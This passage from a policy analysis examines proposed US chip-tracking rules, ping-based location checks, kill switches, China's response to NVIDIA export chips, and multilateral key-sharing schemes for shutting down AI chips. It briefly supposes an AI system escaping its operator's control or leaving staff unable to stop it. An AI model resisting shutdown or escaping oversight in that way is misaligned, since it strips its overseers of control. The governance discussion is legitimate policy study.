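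The negotiated text, which runs to more than 4,000 pages, appeared on 8 December as the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that it takes language from all three chip bills. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026), Shepardson and Freifeld report that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling. They do not say which checks would meet the requirements, when companies would have to start, or whether the kill switch clause is still in the text.

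Keeping or dropping the clause would make only a limited difference. If the negotiators kept it, Commerce could still try to require a kill switch later under the terms of the June amendment. If they dropped it but kept the rest, Commerce would still have no duty to require one. It matters more whether the final text includes the May 2025 requirement that Commerce impose any further mechanism it finds appropriate, because that could lead to a kill switch without anyone in Congress having voted for one.

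Shepardson and Freifeld wrote that the House could vote within days. The Senate would have to pass the same text, and the president would have to sign it. If that happened before the end of the year and the one-year deadline survived, the first checks would become mandatory by the end of 2027. That is more than two years later than if Congress had passed the original bill immediately.

The defence bill's other chip measures use older methods, and the bill still relies mainly on blocking sales to the buyers who worry Congress most. One measure would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and another would press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, who worked on President Biden's National Security Council, told Reuters that the bill would also ban exports of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

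### What a location check can prove

The most technical of the permitted checks is the ping, in which a trusted server times the chip's signed reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the signed reply arrives after 1 millisecond, the signal has covered at most 200 kilometres there and back:

1 ms × 200 km/ms ÷ 2 = 100 km

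The chip must therefore be within 100 kilometres of the server, assuming the signal went by fibre. Radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light, so an operator who built a radio link could keep the chip up to 150 kilometres away, and a cautious regulator would use that larger figure.

The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delays. Each millisecond the chip spends signing also adds 100 kilometres to the limit, unless the server subtracts the known signing time for that chip model. The subtraction is safe only if nobody can make the chip sign faster than expected.

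None of this has to be very precise to catch most smuggling to China, because officials do not need to know which building a chip is in. Take a data centre in Singapore. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so even a signal at the full speed of light would need more than 13 milliseconds to reach it and return:

2 × 2,000 km ÷ 300 km/ms = 13.3 ms

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is not in Hainan or anywhere farther away. That limit leaves plenty of time for slow equipment. Hanoi is harder because it is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. By the same arithmetic, a chip would have to reply to a server there within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China. A data centre that really is in Hanoi might often miss that limit and need an inspection instead.

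Pings look cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates that the servers would cost up to $12.5 million a year. That is the price of 500 H100s, equal in number to about one in every 280 chips smuggled into China in 2024, on the middle estimate. The cost estimate leaves out the staff needed to investigate chips that failed the check, who could easily cost more than the servers.

In its September 2026 study, CSET asks whether location checks are viable and worth their cost, what implementing them would require, and how useful they would be for enforcement. The last two questions matter because a method that works on a test bench may achieve little if operators can avoid installing it or officials do nothing with the results.

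#### Pings or inspections?

Unlike pings, inspectors can visit sites with no network connection, count the chips and look for broken seals. But Rehman points out that the committee's version called only for "periodic" audits. If the owner knows when the inspectors are coming, the chips need to be there only on that day. Rehman acknowledges having no legal background, but the criticism is sound. The Malaysian shell company in the CNAS smuggling case got 2,400 chips past inspectors in much this way.

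Daily pings would have warned the seller the day after somebody unplugged those chips, whereas inspections every six months might have given the buyer time to place several more orders. The best arrangement would probably use both, with inspectors using the pings to decide where to go at short notice.

The third option, an attestation, would suit large American cloud companies. Under the June amendment, a company headquartered in the United States could certify that it still controlled all its chips abroad, if Commerce was satisfied that it kept them secure from installation to disposal. It might then never need to install a ping. Technical checks would fall mostly on foreign owners, as they would under NVIDIA's own plan to make foreign neoclouds use its tracking software.

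A chip can also pass every check and still do work that the export rules are meant to prevent. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and pings and inspections will both correctly show that the chip is in Malaysia. McGuire said the defence bill would also make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips.

#### Would the checks weaken security?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that building location checks into chips would give attackers new ways into the systems that use them, including those of American allies. This is a real risk, since any added firmware can contain mistakes. But checking location by ping requires little more than remote attestation, which NVIDIA's chips already support.

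The possible harm is also limited if designers keep the check separate from the rest of the chip. An attacker who broke the check could fake a location or find out where a company's chips were, but one who took over a kill switch could stop the chips. The objection is therefore much stronger against geofencing than against tracking, and the June amendment treats the two differently. It directs Commerce to weigh the risk of new vulnerabilities before improving the checks, and does not require anything that stops the chip.

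### Why lawmakers chose reports over shutdowns

The drafts do not explain why they call for location checks rather than kill switches, but several reasons are fairly clear from their contents. The May 2025 bill opened by saying that American technology should be the foundation of AI around the world, a goal that would be harder to reach if buyers feared Washington could turn off their chips. Location checks could also use existing technology, which mattered because Congress wanted results within a year.

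Reports are also more forgiving of mistakes. Suppose companies are tracking a million chips abroad, and on an ordinary day 2 per cent fail to answer because of network trouble, although they are working normally. If 5,000 smuggled chips are also silent, officials have 25,000 silent chips to explain, and four-fifths of them are innocent. If silence leads only to a report, the innocent owners have to answer some questions. If silence stops the chip, then at the earlier rental price of $3 an hour the innocent owners lose:

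20,000 × $3 × 24 = $1.44 million a day

The June amendment seems to allow for this. Commerce could require a report to BIS whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, but companies would first get a reasonable time to verify or repair the check.

This reverses the burden in the original bill, which required exporters to report only if they had credible information that something was wrong. Under the June amendment, as with a dead-man's switch, a lack of evidence that all is well could be enough.

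Reports also suit the government's existing powers. If a chip is smuggled into a data centre in China, BIS can fine the company that sold it, refuse that company's next export licence or refer the case to prosecutors. These actions require sound evidence, and a record of when the chip stopped responding would help. The prospect of being caught may deter a reseller from making another deal, but BIS cannot retrieve the smuggled chip, which goes on working.

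### A power to shut down models

Some members of Congress want a federal power to stop AI, but it would apply to the companies that run AI models. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of the largest models.

An order under that bill would go to a company's managers, whose staff would use the ordinary controls described earlier to stop the model. The same chips could start on another customer's job within minutes. This approach is much more selective than a switch in the chip, and Congress could put it into effect far sooner because it needs no new hardware. It would also work inside the United States, where most large AI data centres are and where the June amendment's chip rules would not apply.

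A shutdown order would fail where a hardware switch would be most useful. It cannot stop an operator who ignores it, or a foreign laboratory running a stolen copy of a model on smuggled chips. It also works only if the company still controls its own machines. OpenAI kept enough control to stop its agents in July, but a future system might leave staff with no way to stop it except cutting the building's power.

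This bill probably makes a chip-level switch less likely for domestic use. A lawmaker worried about a dangerous model at an American company can support a shutdown order without asking NVIDIA to redesign anything. The remaining cases for a chip-level switch are those a shutdown order can't cover: smuggled hardware, uncooperative operators and treaties.

### Does tracking lead to a kill switch?

Opponents of the Chip Security Act have some reason to see it as a first step towards a kill switch. Tracking chips by ping would require each one to have a working identity key, firmware that answers to an outside server and an entry in a register. The June amendment would let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. An authoriser would need all of these before it could issue operating licences. The largest missing part would be a mechanism in the chip that can stop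 it from running.

The first version of the bill began with location checks, followed by a study of disabling chips and then a possible requirement. Bill Foster's planned licensing bill would go further.

Successfully tracking chips could create pressure to disable them. If the tracking system showed in 2028 that 50,000 chips had disappeared from data centres in South-East Asia, officials could punish the sellers, but members of Congress would soon ask why the chips were still running. Similarly, California required a lock on phones after a shared database of stolen handsets proved too weak.

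Tracking could also make a switch seem unnecessary. Most smuggling depends on resellers who expect nobody to look for the chips after the sale. If daily checks and a few prosecutions cut smuggling from 140,000 chips a year to 10,000, it would be hard to persuade Congress to risk every legitimate foreign sale to stop the rest. This gives chip makers a reason to make tracking succeed, which may be part of why NVIDIA introduced its own system before the law required one.

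If Commerce chooses pings, the chip will contain a good deal that a later government could turn into a licence check, whereas inspections and company attestations would leave nothing in the chip to reuse. Even with pings in place, a government would still have to add a way to stop the chip, protect it against physical attack and deal with the chips already sold.

Tracking therefore seems more likely to create demand for a kill switch than to provide one, and to create that demand only for export control. A location check cannot show whether an AI system has escaped its operator's control or whether a country is training a model that a treaty forbids, because in both cases the chips may be where they are supposed to be.

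## Would other countries buy chips that a foreign government can switch off?

The best evidence so far comes from China's reaction to the H20, a chip that NVIDIA designed to stay within American export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA.

China's cyber regulator told NVIDIA to explain the H20 chip's "backdoor safety risks" and hand over documents, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' call for tracking in exported chips, and cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that NVIDIA had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them."

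The regulator published no technical evidence. It was partly right about tracking, since NVIDIA privately demonstrated location software later that year. Nobody has produced similar evidence for its claim about remote shutdown.

A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains, so companies could still buy the H20. But officials then urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work, Bloomberg reported in August 2025. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator behind the summons had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another NVIDIA product, the RTX Pro 6000D.

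### Security fears or industrial policy?

The Financial Times also reported a motive unrelated to kill switches. Beijing wanted its own chip industry to grow, and keeping NVIDIA out would help. Officials had compared Chinese processors with the NVIDIA products that American rules allowed into China and concluded that the Chinese ones were now about as good.

Beijing's treatment of the H200, a much more powerful chip, helps separate the two motives. In July 2026, Beijing prepared to let Chinese companies buy a limited number. Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that analysts thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China kept pursuing self-sufficiency. Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running finished models.

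Washington had been more generous. It had approved ten Chinese buyers, each reportedly for up to 100,000 chips, so Beijing was prepared to admit less than a fifth of what the United States allowed:

10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000 chips

200,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 20%

In August, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200 chips. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to two unnamed people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026).

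Chinese officials made an exception for the H200, which Chinese makers could not match, and for the work where China needed it most. This suggests that an American off switch was not their main fear, because losing the H200 would do more damage than losing the weaker H20. Keeping the chips outside the mainland would also do little to prevent a shutdown, since a remote command could reach a data centre in Hong Kong just as easily. Keeping them there might make spying harder, but that is a separate worry.

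Chinese companies seem even less concerned than their government. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of NVIDIA's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules. Few buyers would pay a high price for a machine they expected Washington to turn off, but by the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

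Industrial policy therefore seems to explain most of what Beijing did about purchases, while the security allegation gave officials a legal reason to intervene just as H20 sales were resuming. But the motives overlap, because China had already learned from American export bans that it could suddenly lose its supply of chips. A kill switch could also disable the chips a country had already bought, which a ban leaves working, so proof that one existed would strengthen the case for self-sufficiency.

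How much NVIDIA could lose in China depends on which products had to carry the switch. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family, about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. It then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A switch limited to such chips would mostly endanger sales that Beijing was already restricting. More is at stake with the graphics cards, which have a combined list price of more than $35 billion, about 8 per cent of a year's data-centre sales at the latest rate.

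### Europe and the Gulf

American allies have also argued about kill switches. After the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing some intelligence with it in March 2025, European politicians began to ask whether Washington could also disable the F-35, the American fighter that many of their air forces fly. The Pentagon's F-35 office said the aircraft had no kill switch. Critics replied that one was hardly necessary, because the aircraft depend on American software updates, spare parts and threat-recognition data. ASML's customers depend on the company in much the same way.

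Some governments did change course. Portugal's defence minister cited American unpredictability as a reason to hesitate over the F-35, and Spain ruled it out that August in favour of European aircraft. In Denmark, the chairman of the parliamentary defence committee said he regretted his part in choosing the F-35. But in October, the Danish government decided to buy 16 more, even though President Trump had said for much of the year that he wanted Greenland, a Danish territory.

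A similar argument arose over cloud services. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself. Even if Microsoft was right, European officials had reason to worry that an American order could affect services they used every day. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 per cent of the European cloud market, so few customers could leave quickly.

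Microsoft had already offered European governments some protection that April. It promised to commit in their contracts to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud services. It would also keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange for European partners to take over the services if it lost.

These promises show that European buyers wanted to be able to keep operating without the supplier. An operating licence would remove that option. A European partner could run Microsoft's software from the Swiss backup, but it could not renew a chip's licence if the only signing key was in Washington.

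Gulf states have accepted stricter conditions because they could not otherwise get the chips. In 2024, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 agreed to remove Huawei's equipment and cut its ties with China. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42, with security assurances backed by the American and Emirati governments. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. The published terms are meant to control who uses the chips and where they go, but do not give Washington a way to turn them off.

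The US government can still refuse the next shipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that this is a powerful sanction because chips go out of date too fast to stockpile. Belfield also expected that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent limits on their access. Both have signed deals anyway, but a Gulf state that fell out with the US could keep using the chips it already had for years. The deals are therefore good evidence that buyers will tolerate inspections and reports, but weak evidence that they would accept a kill switch.

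### How much better must the chip be?

A simple calculation shows why a better product can make up for foreign control. Suppose an American chip has a switch, and a rival chip at the same price has no switch but does only 70 per cent as much work. If the buyer expects to lose a share *p* of the year's computing to shutdowns, the American chip is still the better choice when:

1 − *p* > 0.7, or *p* < 30%

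That might suit a company that only rents out computing power. A government has more to lose, because its hospitals, ministries and armed forces may depend on the machines. If each lost hour did ten times as much harm as the computing was worth, the condition would become:

1 − 10*p* > 0.7, or *p* < 3%

| Work the rival chip can do | Shutdown a company would tolerate | Shutdown a government would tolerate |
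|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% of the year (183 days) | 5% (18 days) |
| 70% | 30% (110 days) | 3% (11 days) |
| 95% | 5% (18 days) | 0.5% (2 days) |

The tenfold harm is only an assumption, but a difference of this kind may partly explain why Chinese technology companies wanted more H200s than Beijing would allow in. The table also suggests that a switch becomes harder to sell as rival chips improve, and Huawei's are improving. A buyer has to guess *p* for the whole life of the chip, so a friendly government in Washington today is only partly reassuring. European buyers have also reacted to what a supplier could do, even when there was no sign that it meant to do it, as Oslo's transport authority did with its Chinese buses.

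To compete with a rival chip that is nearly as good, the seller would have to make a shutdown much less likely. Promises can help, but a buyer that shared control of the switch would not have to rely on them.

### Ways of sharing control

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that complied with safeguards set by an international AI agency. The agreement would begin with a register of chips, which could rely at first on reports from just six companies. Random audits would come next. Later, chips would have to carry security features, which might include operating licences. Only the few countries that hold the main parts of the supply chain would have to join at the start.

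This would give buyers access to chips, but not necessarily a say in who can switch them off. Belfield admits that critics might compare it to the nuclear treaty, which divides countries into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. Belfield also thinks the agency would probably start without China. The reply to Chinese objections is that current export controls cut China off, whereas the agreement would at least set out what it had to do to regain access. That is an improvement, but Beijing has already shown with the H200 that it may not want all the access it is offered.

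*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a "pause button" that would combine limits built into the chips, tracking through the supply chain, and legal controls on production and sale. An expert panel would regularly revise the limits as algorithms improved. The paper describes what a pause would require, without assuming that governments are ready for these measures.

Splitting the keys between states would give buyers a direct say. Aarne and Petrie describe the international body such a scheme would eventually need. It would set the standard for the security hardware, keep registers of factories, chips and data centres, and decide which chips were powerful enough to matter. Each major bloc could station someone at the factories that make the guarantee processors. The equipment there could be locked to make only the approved design until a representative of the body authorised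 a change. The body would also assign finished chips to customers at random, so that a state that had secretly altered one batch could not arrange to buy it.

Rival blocs could also build the tamper-proof enclosures for each other's chips. If China made the enclosures for American chips and the United States made those for Chinese chips, each would have a reason to build something the other could not open. Aarne and Petrie would not have rivals make each other's guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw in the licensing mechanism might let the country that made the processor restrict the other's chips.

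A switch is also easier to accept if everyone has one, as with the locks Kennedy ordered for both American and allied forces. This would be a large concession by the United States, which has bought most of the AI computing sold since 2022 and so would lose the most in a worldwide shutdown. The location rules Congress has been considering would not even apply to chips inside the country.

Petrie and colleagues nonetheless think that such an agreement could be stable. In their model, a state that cheats might have up to a 75 per cent chance of winning the AI race. It should still prefer the agreement if it believes that uncontrolled development carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that winning would be no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the present balance of power. A rough version of the arithmetic gives the same answer. If the agreement is worth 1, and defeat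 and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating is worth:

90% × 75% × 1.5 = 1.01

The two choices are then almost equal, and a higher risk of catastrophe would favour the agreement. But if a government thought winning would be twice as good as the present balance, cheating would be worth 1.35 and the agreement would probably fail. The model helps show what governments would have to believe for the agreement to hold, but nobody knows whether they hold those beliefs.

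A state that makes its own chips could also leave gradually by producing new ones without the switch. Fast growth in computing capacity, which would help to spread a switch, would help a state escape one just as much. If the state's capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's recently has, chips without a switch would make up 62 per cent of it after one year.

### Three signatures out of five

Suppose five states each hold a key, and every AI chip needs a new licence each month, signed by at least three of them. Any three states could then stop the chips by refusing to sign.

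The chips could instead run by default and stop only on an "off" command signed by three states. It would still take three states to stop the chips and three to block a shutdown, but a state that does not answer would now count against the shutdown rather than for it. Suppose two states want a shutdown, two oppose it, and the fifth has just lost its government and does not answer. The chips would stop under the licence rule, because only two states would sign the renewal, but would keep running under the command rule, because only two would sign the shutdown.

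If the rule requires four signatures, the numbers reverse as well:

| Rule | States needed to stop the chips | States needed to block a stop | Result if two are for, two against and one silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence needs three signatures | 3 | 3 | Chips stop |
| "Off" command needs three signatures | 3 | 3 | Chips run |
| Licence needs four signatures | 2 | 4 | Chips stop |
| "Off" command needs four signatures | 4 | 2 | Chips run |

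A buyer that fears losing its chips should therefore prefer the last rule, because it would need only one ally to prevent a shutdown. A state that fears a runaway AI system should prefer a licence that requires four signatures, because it could then stop the chips with only one ally. Both arrangements could truthfully be advertised as requiring four out of five states to agree.

It also matters who the five are. Suppose they were the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, China and India. Under a three-signature rule, the first three could together refuse to license China's chips, because China and India would have only two signatures. China could ask for a two-signature rule, but then it and India could keep the chips running when the other three wanted a pause.

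Another safeguard would be to renew either every member's chip licences or none of them. The United States and its allies could then stop China's chips only by stopping their own. This would suit a worldwide pause, but it could not be used to punish a single member that cheated.

### Would a veto make the switch useless?

In a crisis, the state that expects to gain most from a dangerous AI system may be the one whose consent is needed to stop it. The United Nations Security Council has a similar problem. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its own invasion of Ukraine.

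The objection is strongest against an "off" command. With licences, states can use a veto to stop the chips rather than protect them. Belfield describes a scheme in which chips start a large training run only after every party has approved it, and calls this "akin to distributing a veto". A single worried state could then block the run, or hold up other countries' work over an unrelated trade dispute, so members would probably accept the rule only for the very largest runs. Ordinary services could continue under a licence that was easier to renew.

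Speed is a harder problem. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives two examples of limits that might trigger closer scrutiny, a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second and a training run of 10^25 operations in total. A cluster at the first limit, running at full speed, would reach the second in:

10^25 ÷ 10^20 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

A monthly licence would be far too slow to stop such a run once it had started. Petrie and colleagues would let the parties shorten the interval between required firmware updates when needed, and licences could work the same way. But the parties might also disagree about when to shorten it, so they would have to agree on an emergency rule in advance. For example, they might let any two states shorten every licence to one day for two weeks, while still requiring three refusals to stop the chips.

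Five governments could still take too long to agree in an emergency that lasted a few hours. A government could act faster inside its own borders, without anyone else's consent, by ordering operators to stop or cutting their power. The shared switch would matter for chips in other countries, where the only alternatives might be persuasion, sanctions or force.

Advocates of a veto can also reply that without one there might be no switch at all. The great powers insisted on a veto before they would join the United Nations, and China seems unlikely to put its data centres under a system that its rivals could use against it. But if every major power can block a shutdown, the switch will work only when they all agree to stop, and then each could give the order at home. The switch would be useful mainly against a state that agreed to stop but secretly carried on.
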